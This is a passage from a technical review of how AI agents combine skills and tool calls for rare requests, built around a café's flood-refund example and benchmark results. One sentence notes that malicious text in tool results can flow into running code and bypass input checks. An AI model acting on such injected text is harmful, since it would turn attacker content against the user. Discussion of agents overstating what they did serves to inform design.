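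The program can react to results while it runs. The line `if confirmation` ensures that only customers with a completed refund get the message. But the program can handle only problems the model wrote code for. It doesn't check for notes about cash repayments, so it would pay that customer twice. The model can't correct anything until the program finishes or crashes. After a crash, the model has to find out which refunds went through before it reruns any of the program.

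Patel and colleagues compared programs with ordinary tool calls, which the model writes in a structured data format called JSON, on 309 tasks from the tool-calling benchmark BFCL v4. Programs did as well or better with 11 of the 14 models tested, but their average over all 14 was slightly lower (77.0%, against 78.6% for ordinary calls). Three OpenAI models lowered the average because they wrote line breaks as literal characters, which crashed any program longer than one line. Without those three models, programs averaged 82.3% and ordinary calls 78.0%.

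The advantage grew with the length of the sequence. In chains of 12 or more calls, where each depends on the one before, programs led by 18.8 percentage points. However, the functions in this benchmark only return the inputs they receive, so the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves. For instance, they had to calculate a circle's circumference instead of reading it from the first function's result. The experiment therefore tests whether models can write a long chain of correct calls, but not whether they properly use real results, such as the café's booking numbers, which no model could work out itself.

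Programs don't always use fewer tokens either. Their instructions add a fixed number of tokens, and Patel and colleagues found that programs saved tokens overall only above about 26 parallel calls. A program would therefore save tokens on the café's 40 refunds.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open-weight models with tools that return results. Each model could search for tools and run up to three programs per task. Programs cut token use by 70% to 90%. They also clearly raised success for two of the models, but the third model's gain was small enough to be chance. Rai fixed the main hypotheses before running the final test, which makes the result more credible, but the tools were simulated and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates.

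The benefits also extend to robots. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had a 14% higher success rate with programs than with tool calls and used 65% fewer tokens. In one episode, a robot had to pick up a bowl and put it somewhere else. The agent using tool calls moved one step at a time, received three camera images after every move and needed 17 model calls. The agent using programs wrote six short ones and asked for only five images. It used its fourth program to check its grip before carrying the bowl.

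*Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, its program-writing system completed 98.2% of ordinary test tasks, compared with 61.0% for a ReAct agent. But the two used different models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the programs and Claude Opus 4.5 for ReAct), and the program writer could also submit its work to the benchmark's own checker, read the errors and revise. These differences, rather than the use of programs, may explain most of the gap. Nobody has written a checker for the café's flood request, so an agent handling it would not have that help.

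Programs also add security risks. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool results flow straight into running code, where malicious text can bypass the usual input checks.

For the flood, I expect several short programs to work best because each pause between them gives the model a chance to catch a problem.

The first program could run `sales_report` and `find_bookings` and print the records. The model could read them, including the note about the cash repayment, and then write a second program for the other 39 refunds and their messages. It could look at any failures before pausing the deliveries and emailing the insurer. That would take about four model calls instead of 84.

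### Fitting one skill's output to the next one's input

The program above contains `b["amount"]`, which works only if `find_bookings` returns a list of records that each have a field named exactly `amount`. A model that writes a program has to handle output it has never seen, whereas in the step-by-step loop it reads the records first and can see what the field is called.

Rai measured how much this matters by running the same tasks with and without a short description of what each tool returns.

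| Model | Ordinary tool calls | Programs, outputs not described | Programs, outputs described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with ordinary calls. Qwen did almost as well without them. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so the descriptions that come with real tools may help less.

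A wrong guess can also do damage. Suppose the program expects `refund` to return a record with a field called `id`, but `refund` returns the confirmation number as plain text. The first refund goes through, and the program crashes on the next line. If the model fixes that line and runs everything again, the first customer gets two refunds.

A typed interface reduces such errors by specifying the kind of value for each input and output, such as text, a number, a date or a list of booking records. Software can then check that one skill's output matches the next skill's input before anything runs. This check would catch an attempt to pass all 40 records to `refund` at once, a missing amount, or a file passed to `sales_report` instead of a date.

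Type checks don't catch values that have the right type but the wrong meaning. If booking numbers and customer numbers are both text, `refund` will accept either. If `find_bookings` gives amounts in pence and `refund` expects pounds, a £45 booking turns into a £4,500 refund. Developers can prevent some of these mistakes with narrower types, such as separate ones for booking numbers and customer numbers, or for pence and pounds.

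Choosing the wrong tool was a bigger problem than connecting the right ones badly in *DisasterBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning with typed tools for disaster response. Across 14 models and five planning methods, the first error in a plan was a wrong tool in 48.8% of cases, a wrongly assigned input in 35.8% and a fault in the plan's structure in 15.4%. A type check would catch only some of these errors, because a wrong tool can still accept the inputs it gets.

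### Testing whether any sequence exists

If each skill has known inputs and outputs, a program can work out whether the library can meet a request. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives an exact test for this, although its main result is that two sets of capabilities that are each safe can be unsafe together.

Spera models a library as a capability hypergraph, H = (V, F), where V is a set of capabilities and F is a set of rules for getting new ones. A rule (S, T) fires only when every capability in the input set S is present, and it then makes every capability in the output set T present too. For example, `email_file` needs both the sales report and the insurer's address. A single rule can require both, which an arrow in an ordinary graph can't do because it connects only one item to another.

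The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by firing rules. To compute it, start with C₀ = A and repeat this step until nothing changes:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {all outputs of rules whose inputs are all in Cᵢ}

In the café example, A contains the week's dates, the supplier's name and the insurer's address. In the first round, `find_bookings` adds the booking records, `sales_report` adds the report and `pause_order` adds the paused deliveries. The second round adds the refunds and the email to the insurer. If the rule for `message_customer` requires both a booking record and a refund, the third round adds the messages. A fourth round adds nothing, so the set after the third round is the closure.

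Spera's planning theorem states that a plan leading from A to a set of goals G exists if and only if G ⊆ cl(A). Each step of a valid plan uses only capabilities already present, so the plan can't lead outside the closure. Conversely, firing the rules as their inputs become available gives a plan for everything inside it. All four of the café's goals are in the closure, so a plan for them exists, but there is no plan that produces the loss adjuster's signed form, because it is outside the closure.

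Spera's example is booking a trip to Paris, with 12 capabilities and eight rules. The system starts with the traveller's intentions and a user profile. The intentions unlock the flight search, hotel search and visa check. Together, the two searches and the profile unlock price optimisation, which leads to the hotel booking and, once the visa check is done, the flight booking. Over five rounds, the closure grows from 2 capabilities to 5, 6, 8, 11 and finally 12. The last capability added is a discounted package, which requires the flight, hotel and insurance. Without the user profile, the system would get no further than the two searches and the visa check.

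The test is fast. The algorithm keeps a count of each rule's missing inputs and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k inputs per rule, it takes on the order of n + mk operations, so a library with 1,000 capabilities and 500 rules of up to four inputs needs only a few thousand. The plan from the proof can contain useless steps because the algorithm fires every rule it can, so a planner would still have to work backwards from the goals and remove them.

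Steps that need several inputs are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded or constructed tool sequences from two public benchmarks, although an automatic rule inferred many of the dependencies.

### When one step changes what another needs

Spera assumes that a capability, once gained, stays available, so the closure never shrinks. This assumption makes the test simple and fast, but also unreliable for the café.

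If `sales_report` subtracts refunds and the insurer needs the takings before refunds, the agent has to run the report before issuing any. The hypergraph treats running the report last as equally valid, because its inputs are still present after the refunds. The plan from Spera's proof would put the report first, but only because its inputs are ready one round earlier. If the dates for the report had to come from the booking records, both steps would become possible in the same round, and nothing in the model would favour running the report first.

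Classical planning can represent the problem. In STRIPS, an action can make a fact false. The café's planner would start with the fact "the accounts show the original takings". `sales_report` requires this fact, and `refund` makes it false. Any valid plan then has to run the report before the first refund.

This makes planning much harder in the worst case. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states, which is over a trillion for 40 facts. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. If actions never make facts false and never require a fact to be false, deciding whether a plan exists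 becomes as easy as computing Spera's closure, but finding the shortest plan remains hard.

For the café, this amount of computation hardly matters. If the messages have to follow the refunds, only 60 orders of the six skills meet the basic conditions, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. The difficulty is that somebody must have recorded that `refund` changes the totals that `sales_report` reads. A planner can't account for an effect missing from the skill's description, and a language model can do so only by guessing or reading the code.

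In hierarchical task networks, some of that knowledge comes from methods that people write for breaking up large tasks. The planner applies these methods until only basic actions remain. A method for closing a business for a week might put the report first, then the refunds and messages, then the paused deliveries. The planner could follow this order without being given the reasons for it, but the method's author would need to know that it works.

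Good methods can save a lot of searching, but hierarchical planning in its most general form is undecidable, so no algorithm can always tell whether a plan exists. The bigger drawback for rare requests is that nobody will have written a method for the whole task. A smaller method, such as one for refunding a customer and then sending a message, could still form part of a new sequence. Sohrabi and colleagues apply this idea to language models by extracting reusable pieces from programs that worked.

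### Training a model to predict the sequence

A model can learn from examples which skills usually go together, instead of reasoning about inputs and effects. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called SkillComposer to predict which skills a task needs, how many and in what order. Two other papers use almost the same name for different systems. *SkillComposer* (2026) changes the skills themselves, and *Skill-Composer* (2026) assembles a set of skills from several online marketplaces.

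Zhao and colleagues' system chooses from a fixed library of 196 skills. It reads the task and each skill's name and description, then outputs one skill at a time until it outputs a stop symbol. For a request to find river stations in Michigan that flooded in a particular week, it should output a skill that fetches flood thresholds, one that downloads water levels and one that compares the two. A separate agent then loads the skills' full instructions in that order and carries out the task.

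At each position, every skill i gets this score:

score(i) = ℓ(i) + α r(i) + β σ(i)

Here ℓ(i) comes from the part of the model that takes account of the skills chosen so far, r(i) measures how closely the skill's description matches the words of the task, and σ(i) estimates whether the skill belongs anywhere in the sequence. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. The word match helps with skills that appear in few training examples.

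The training data had to be mostly artificial. Only 65 of the 9,872 examples were real tasks written by people. Gemini models wrote the rest, of which 2,880 need one skill and 6,927 need two to five. To choose realistic combinations, Zhao and colleagues built a graph that links two skills if one produces what the other uses, or if agents had used them together in real tasks.

In the hardest test, SkillComposer predicted the skills needed for the 65 real tasks, which had been left out of its training. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted skills that were needed with the share of needed skills that the method predicted.

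| Method | F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to write the sequence as text | 43.6% | 16.9% |
| Embedding search, best three skills | 58.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing from the full list | 59.9% | 15.4% |
| Keyword search, best two skills | 60.6% | 10.8% |
| SkillComposer | 62.9% | 20.0% |
| Keyword search, given the correct number of skills | 74.2% | 47.7% |

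SkillComposer did best among the methods that were not given the correct number of skills, but it found exactly the right set for only 13 of the 65 tasks, two more than the trained Qwen model. A simple keyword search did far better when it was given that number. Deciding when to stop adding skills therefore seems to be a large part of the problem.

These measures also barely test the order of skills. F1 and exact match ignore it, and the paper's ranking measures check only whether needed skills come before unneeded ones. SkillComposer outputs an ordered list of skills, but Zhao and colleagues never directly test whether that order is right.

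Zhao and colleagues tested whether SkillComposer's predictions help agents finish tasks, using 75 tasks from SkillsBench with three attempts at each. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 22.2% of runs without skills, 29.3% with the whole library in its prompt, 44.0% with the top three results from an embedding search and 45.3% with SkillComposer. It reached 51.1% with skills that people had chosen for each task. Gemini 3 Pro similarly scored 41.8% with the search and 44.0% with SkillComposer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from loading a few relevant skills, whether the search or SkillComposer picks them. SkillComposer's lead over the search was three runs out of 225 for GPT-5.2-Codex and five for Gemini 3 Pro. The real tasks in SkillComposer's normal training data also came from SkillsBench, and the researchers don't say whether they removed those tasks for this test.

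SkillComposer's most common mistake on longer tasks was to stop one skill too early. For a mathematical proof that needed two skills, it chose a collection of short notes and left out the main guide to proving theorems. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mistake to training data in which most sequences have three skills or fewer. The flood request needs six skills, more than any of the artificial training tasks, and stopping one skill early could leave the insurer without its report.

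## How well do agents handle requests for which no procedure exists?

To handle the flood request, the payments assistant has to use each skill properly, which for `sales_report` means following the company's rules on tips and cancelled orders. It also has to combine six skills in a way nobody has shown it. And if one of the six were missing, it would have to recognise that no combination of the others could do the whole job. A single success rate mixes these three abilities, so a developer who sees a score of 60% can't tell which needs work.

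### Using a skill that fits the task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help when they suit the task. Their benchmark, *SkillsBench*, has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. They estimate that a specialist without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks, and longer for another 28. An agent attempts every task three times with skills that people chose for it and three times without skills, and nobody tells the agent which skills to open.

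Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, agents succeeded in 33.9% of runs without skills and 50.5% with them. Skills improved every pairing, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Success rates rose most in natural science (28.8 points). They rose least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), probably because models already know more of the procedures in those two fields.

On 13 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method the model would otherwise have used. Agents also gained less on tasks with four or more skills (10.1 points) than on tasks with two or three (19.0 points). Extra skills may give conflicting advice, but tasks that need many skills may also be harder.

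The newest scores are on the testing company Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) leaderboard, updated on 19 November. With skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at 69.8%, for nine cents a task, followed by Grok 4.5 at 66.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 65.9%. The benchmark has 87 tasks, so DeepSeek's lead over Grok 4.5 is about three tasks. The order doesn't follow general ability closely. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%, and Grok 4.6 scored ten points less than Grok 4.5. The leaderboard has no result for GPT-6 Astra. Skills still help recent models, adding 17.6 points for Grok 4.6 and 21.0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

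If nobody has written a skill for a request, the agent could write one before it starts. Li and colleagues tried this with three pairings, and all three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others used up effort on writing skills that they needed for the task itself, or wrote wrong instructions that were stated confidently. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.3 points in the first version of the benchmark, but that version had different tasks and agents.

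Scores from different versions are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed. The 53.17% that Yao and colleagues report for SkillTrace therefore means little when compared with a score from another version.

The average gain of 16.6 points is also probably higher than it would be for work in general, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

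### Searching a library for help

Rare requests don't come with hand-picked skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* argues that the skills in SkillsBench come close to spelling out the solutions. In its example, the task is to find flooded river stations, and the three skills provided leave the agent little to work out. Li and colleagues did reject skills that gave away answers, file names or exact commands, but a set of skills can leave those out and still cover every step.

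The study therefore gave three models less and less help on 84 of the tasks, using a library of 34,198 public skills. The table shows success rates.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The task's own skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search results from the library plus the task's own skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
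| Search results from the library alone | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

A long-tail request is most like the fourth row, where the library holds many skills but nobody chose any of them for the task. With that library of 34,000 skills, Claude scored three points higher than with no skills, and the other two models scored slightly lower. With 84 tasks and three attempts at each, chance could explain differences this small. The much larger drop from the first row to the fourth is harder to explain by chance.

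Agents can get more out of imperfect skills by rewriting them. In a further test, the agent tried the task, judged which of the skills it had found were useful, and merged the good parts into new skills. This raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included skills made for the task, but the rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.9%, when it didn't.

The same method worked well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose designers did not have skills in mind. Claude solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills from the library and 65.5% after rewriting them. In one task, it found a skill on splitting a neural network across processors and another on writing custom gradient calculations. Neither was enough, but with a merged version it wrote a program that passed every test. GPT-5.4 rated how well Claude's search results covered each task, and the average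 was 4.02 out of 5 on Terminal-Bench and 3.49 on SkillsBench when the tasks' own skills were excluded. This supports the study's conclusion that rewriting can improve relevant material but can't supply knowledge that the library lacks.

### Combining skills a model has mastered singly

Outsiders can't easily test whether a commercial model can combine known skills in a new way, because they don't know which combinations were in its training data. Researchers mostly train smaller open models instead and leave some combinations out of the training data.

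The 2023 benchmark CompWoB joined simple web tasks into longer ones. Models that performed well on the simple tasks did not reliably do so on the longer ones, according to *CompoWorld* (2026). Those models are now obsolete, but newer experiments have found similar gaps.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested whether simulated robots could recombine skills they had already learned. In six of the training tasks, the robot picks up an object and puts it in a particular place. Recombining these objects and places gives nine more pairs, and the researchers tested five of them, leaving out any that might be physically harder. The robots had learned each pick and each place in another task. Four models averaged 88.8% to 97.4% on the six familiar pairs, but only 2.0% to 50.9% on the five new ones.

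*OMEGA* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics. Training models on separate skills with reinforcement learning often raised their accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models then failed on problems that needed two of the skills together.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The skills in this study were functions that change a string of text. For example, if f reverses a word and g doubles each letter, then g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". Once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to work out combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than any in its training. Training it on the same data with next-token prediction did not produce this ability. The data sets on Hugging Face include 500,000 training problems with one function, another 500,000 with two, and about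 2,000 test problems with eight.

The difference may depend on whether the model practises any combinations during training. *OMEGA* left them out, while *Composition-RL* (2026) included them by joining two problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. *Composition-RL* then tested the models on chains of three problems. The table gives the average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on two-part chains |
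|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but a chain of three problems uses the same kind of link as a chain of two. Passing one answer to the next problem is also simpler than working out that `sales_report` should run before `refund`.

Practice on combinations doesn't always work either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could already solve each part practised on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning improved its results only if it had first studied worked examples of two-part chains. The paper acknowledges a tension with the findings of Yuan, Chen and colleagues. One likely reason for the failure is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a model that never completes a chain gets no rewards to learn from.

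Some combinations also remain harder than others of the same size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned shallow, balanced calculations first and stayed weak at those nested on the right, such as 50 − (8 ÷ (3 + 1)), where the subtraction can't be done until the part in brackets is worked out.

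An agent with a skill library usually gets its skills as text in the prompt, without any training on them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this by giving open models examples of simple tasks in the prompt, then asking for a task that combined them. The simple examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models had trouble recognising which skill belonged to which step. Matching each example to its step helped. Today's leading models may well do better on such short exercises, but Li and colleagues' smaller gains on tasks with four or more skills suggest that the problem remains.

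### Why practice on single skills may not be enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on operations such as inserting a number into a list. One copy practised single operations, and the other practised sequences in which each operation worked on the result of the last. The researchers trained both for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested them on lengths of up to 30.

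The copy that practised sequences did well on both sequences and single operations, while the one that practised single operations gained little on sequences. The gap widened when the sequences switched between inserting and deleting, and was widest when the work split into branches that later merged. On these branching tasks, the copy that practised single operations was almost perfect at each operation, but its success on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero. Even the copy that practised sequences got much worse as these tasks grew longer. The café's request also has branches, since the booking records lead to both refunds and messages.

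He and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on failure:

Pr[F] ≤ C × ε

Here F is the event that the model fails the whole task, and ε is its average error rate in single-skill practice. C measures how badly the practice covers the situations that arise in the task. It is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the number of times a situation comes up in an average run to its share of the practice.

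Suppose every flood request includes one customer whose refund has failed, and the assistant has to decide what to tell that customer. If only 1 in 1,000 practice exercises involves this situation, C is at least 1,000. A model that always gets this situation wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on the exercises but fails every flood request.

C is at least the number of steps, even if the practice matches the task perfectly. For a task with 84 calls and an error rate of 0.5%, the smallest possible C gives an upper limit of 42% on the failure rate. If the task includes a situation that never came up during practice, the formula gives no limit. An agent that spots and repairs its mistakes can do better than the worst case.

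The reverse transfer, from combinations to parts, is easier to explain. If a wrong first step ruins the whole sequence, a model that usually completes sequences must usually get the first step right. Practice on combinations can therefore also teach the parts, at least those that come first.

He and colleagues also ran a small trial on BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark that Patel and colleagues used. Practice on single-call requests did not carry over well to requests that needed several calls, but practice on several calls worked for both. The calls in that trial were independent, so the models did not have to pass results between tools. Practice on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that needed an entirely new skill, such as arranging points in several dimensions.

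### Splitting a new task into familiar pieces

A harness can reduce how much the model has to generalise. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, point out that the growing prompt of a step-by-step loop can become unlike anything in the model's training data. Their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, keeps long material outside the prompt. The model writes a program that splits the material and gives each piece to a fresh model call. For the café, one call might read a single booking and its notes, whether the owner had 40 bookings or 4,000.

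Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The training tasks had at most 64,000 tokens, while the longest test used up to 4 million. With a recursive harness, results on the long tasks closely followed results on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Training also carried over between subjects. For example, practice with a collection of questions improved the model's results on a collection of spam messages.

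The benefit depended on the kind of harness. Programs alone were enough when code could solve the task, such as following links in a graph. When each piece of the task needed judgement, as in labelling messages, the harness that could pass pieces to other model calls did best.

In these experiments, the training and test tasks could share a plan, such as labelling every item and counting the labels, which the model had to apply to more or different material. In the flood case, this ability would help the agent with the 40 refunds and messages, but the agent would still have to devise the overall plan, including when to run the sales report.

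### Unfamiliar tools and services

A rare request may also involve tools that the model never used in training. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning leads a model to represent tools more by the application they belong to than by what they do. Such a model might treat a café's refund tool as more like the café's other tools than like an airline's refund tool, so its experience with airline refunds would help it less. Trying a plausible new tool can teach an agent how that tool works, but trying unrelated ones can use up its allowed calls.

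Tests on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, give some evidence that learning to write skills for one kind of task helps with others. *SkillComposer* (not Zhao and colleagues' system of the same name) trained a small model to write skills, using only the shop tasks for training. With the skills this model wrote, a small agent's score rose by 13.7 points to 82.5 on airline tasks and by 2.5 points to 95.6 on telephone tasks. A larger agent gained 6.0 and 4.4 points. Self-written skills did poorly on SkillsBench, but these results suggest that a model can learn to write useful ones.

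These scores are high, but all three services handle recognisable types of customer problem. AppWorld goes a little further, with tasks that involve several apps, but Sohrabi and colleagues' high score there relied on the benchmark's own checker. *CompoWorld* combines independent services into training tasks in which one service depends on information or changes from another, and automatically checks that each task works. Given He and colleagues' results, this seems a better way to prepare agents for requests like the café's than practising with each service separately.

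### Recognising that no combination will do

Every task in the tests so far has a solution. If the payments company had never built `pause_order`, the library would have no direct way to stop the supplier's deliveries, and a good agent would have to notice this and tell the owner.

Some BFCL categories test how models handle requests they can't fulfill with what they have been given. In the irrelevance tests, none of the available functions suits the request, so the model should not call any. Other tests are conversations in which the designers have removed a function that the request needs, or the user has left out a necessary detail. The model should point out what is missing and wait, then finish the task once a later message supplies it.

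A model that never called a function would get a perfect score on the irrelevance tests, so a good score there is meaningful only if the model also makes calls when it should. The overall success rate in the conversations doesn't show how often models act too soon, because a model can also fail by making a mistake once it has what it needs.

For skill libraries, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* comes closer to measuring that. When the library contained none of the skills chosen for a task, Claude Opus 4.6 still loaded at least one skill in 16.3% of runs, Kimi K2.5 in 37.7%, and Qwen3.5 in 54.8%. Loading a skill was not always a mistake, because a general skill can be partly useful. The agent could also still solve the tasks without any skill. But on average, Kimi and Qwen did not benefit from the skills they loaded.

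Agents used skills more often after rewriting them. When Claude adapted the skills it found by searching to the task, it loaded skills in 61.1% of runs, up from 16.3%, but it solved no more tasks than before. A skill that an agent has tailored to a request will look relevant even if it lacks the knowledge the request requires. Similarly, an assistant that tried to write its own `pause_order` could produce instructions that sound right but still have no access to the supplier's ordering system.

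The café example shows why an agent needs more options than acting or declining. Five of the six skills would still work, and the refunds don't depend on the deliveries. The assistant should tell the owner straight away that it can't pause the supplier's deliveries, since the next one may be due in the morning, and then get on with the rest. It might also offer to send the supplier a letter with `email_file`, which would help as long as it described the letter as a request and didn't report the deliveries as paused. Under a test that expects no calls, the letter would count as an error.

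Missing information can be just as serious. If the café has three suppliers and the owner writes only "pause the supplier", `pause_order` will accept any of the three names. The assistant has to ask which one, because a wrong guess would look like a success in the trace.

Software could help with part of this. Spera's closure test would show that pausing deliveries is impossible without `pause_order`, if someone has recorded each skill's inputs and outputs accurately. The model would still have to translate the owner's message into the right goals. If it recorded the goal as "supplier informed" instead of "deliveries paused", the test would find a plan that doesn't pause deliveries.

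### What the benchmarks can show about real rare requests

Once a task is public, developers can prepare for it. The SkillsBench data set is openly available on Hugging Face, and Zhao and colleagues built their training examples from SkillsBench tasks before testing their system on the same benchmark. Published tasks may also end up in a model's training data by accident, and Li and colleagues say they can't rule out memorisation. Their comparison of results with and without skills should be less affected, because a model that has memorised a solution should do well in both cases, but its absolute score would still be too high.

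Official SkillsBench scores also leave out runs that exceed the time limit. Excluding them makes sense if slow servers caused the delay, but a café owner whose request timed out would call it a failure.

Lack of variety is a bigger limitation. He and colleagues used five kinds of data structure, the robot study had 11 pairs of objects and places, and τ²-Bench covers three industries. Tests on hundreds of variants within such a set can measure the success rate on that type of task precisely, but they give little information about other types. SkillsBench is more varied, and Zhao and colleagues note that many skills appear in only one or two of their training tasks. But SkillsBench's creators had to think of each task, find skills for it and write a checker, which is more preparation than a long-tail request gets.

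The payments company could get better evidence by collecting new customer requests that matched none of its workflows, drawing 200 at random and replaying them in dummy accounts. It should leave in requests that the library can't meet, and score separately whether the assistant used each skill correctly, found a working combination and admitted what it couldn't do. With 200 requests and a success rate of about 60%, the margin of error would be around seven percentage points. Staff would have to judge most of the results by hand.

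## Why do composed sequences fail, and what makes them more reliable?

Suppose the payments assistant gets each call right 99% of the time. The flood request takes 84 calls, so an assistant that makes them one at a time will finish without an error less than half the time.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other steps, a sequence of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For the café this is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%. To finish without a fault 95% of the time, the assistant would need to get 99.94% of its calls right, which allows about one error in 1,600 calls.

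Checking results helps a lot, at least on paper. Suppose the harness checks every result, catches 80% of the errors and has the agent try again once. A step then succeeds with this probability:

p + (1 − p) × 0.8 × p

The first term covers steps that succeed on the first attempt, and the second covers steps that fail, get caught and succeed on the second. With p at 99%, catching and retrying failures raises the success rate per step to 99.79%, and the chance that all 84 calls succeed rises from 43% to 84%.

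This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But some errors have a lasting cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in a skill's instructions, and the agent will make them again. If half of the errors are like this, the success rate for the whole sequence is only 60%. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which isn't true when the agent issues a wrong refund.

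An agent that writes programs makes far fewer decisions. Four model calls at 99% each would all succeed 96% of the time, though a whole program is harder to get right than a single call. Errors in a program also do more damage at once. If two assistants each handle 40 refunds per run and get 1% of refunds wrong, their errors can still be distributed differently. The first makes its errors independently, so about a third of its runs contain a wrong refund, usually only one. The second writes a loop that is correct in 99% of runs and wrong for all 40 customers in the rest. Its success rate is much higher, but both assistants make the same number of wrong refunds in the long run. A simple precaution is to run the loop for one booking and check that refund before running the other 39.

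### Testing the formula on real tasks

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, has data that can be used to test whether errors occur at random. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

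*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a version of pⁿ for these tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so its 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

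The table compares this prediction with results from METR's original set of tasks. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon for GPT-5 comes from METR's report, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
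|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is close for the oldest model and far too high for the newest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced these horizons, also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

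Uneven difficulty can explain a gap like this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 20 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 73 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only 14 minutes, because it often fails the hard tasks even when they are short.

METR's results fit this picture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the sets of repeated runs in METR's newer data. In 83% of the sets, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length mattered and the runs were independent.

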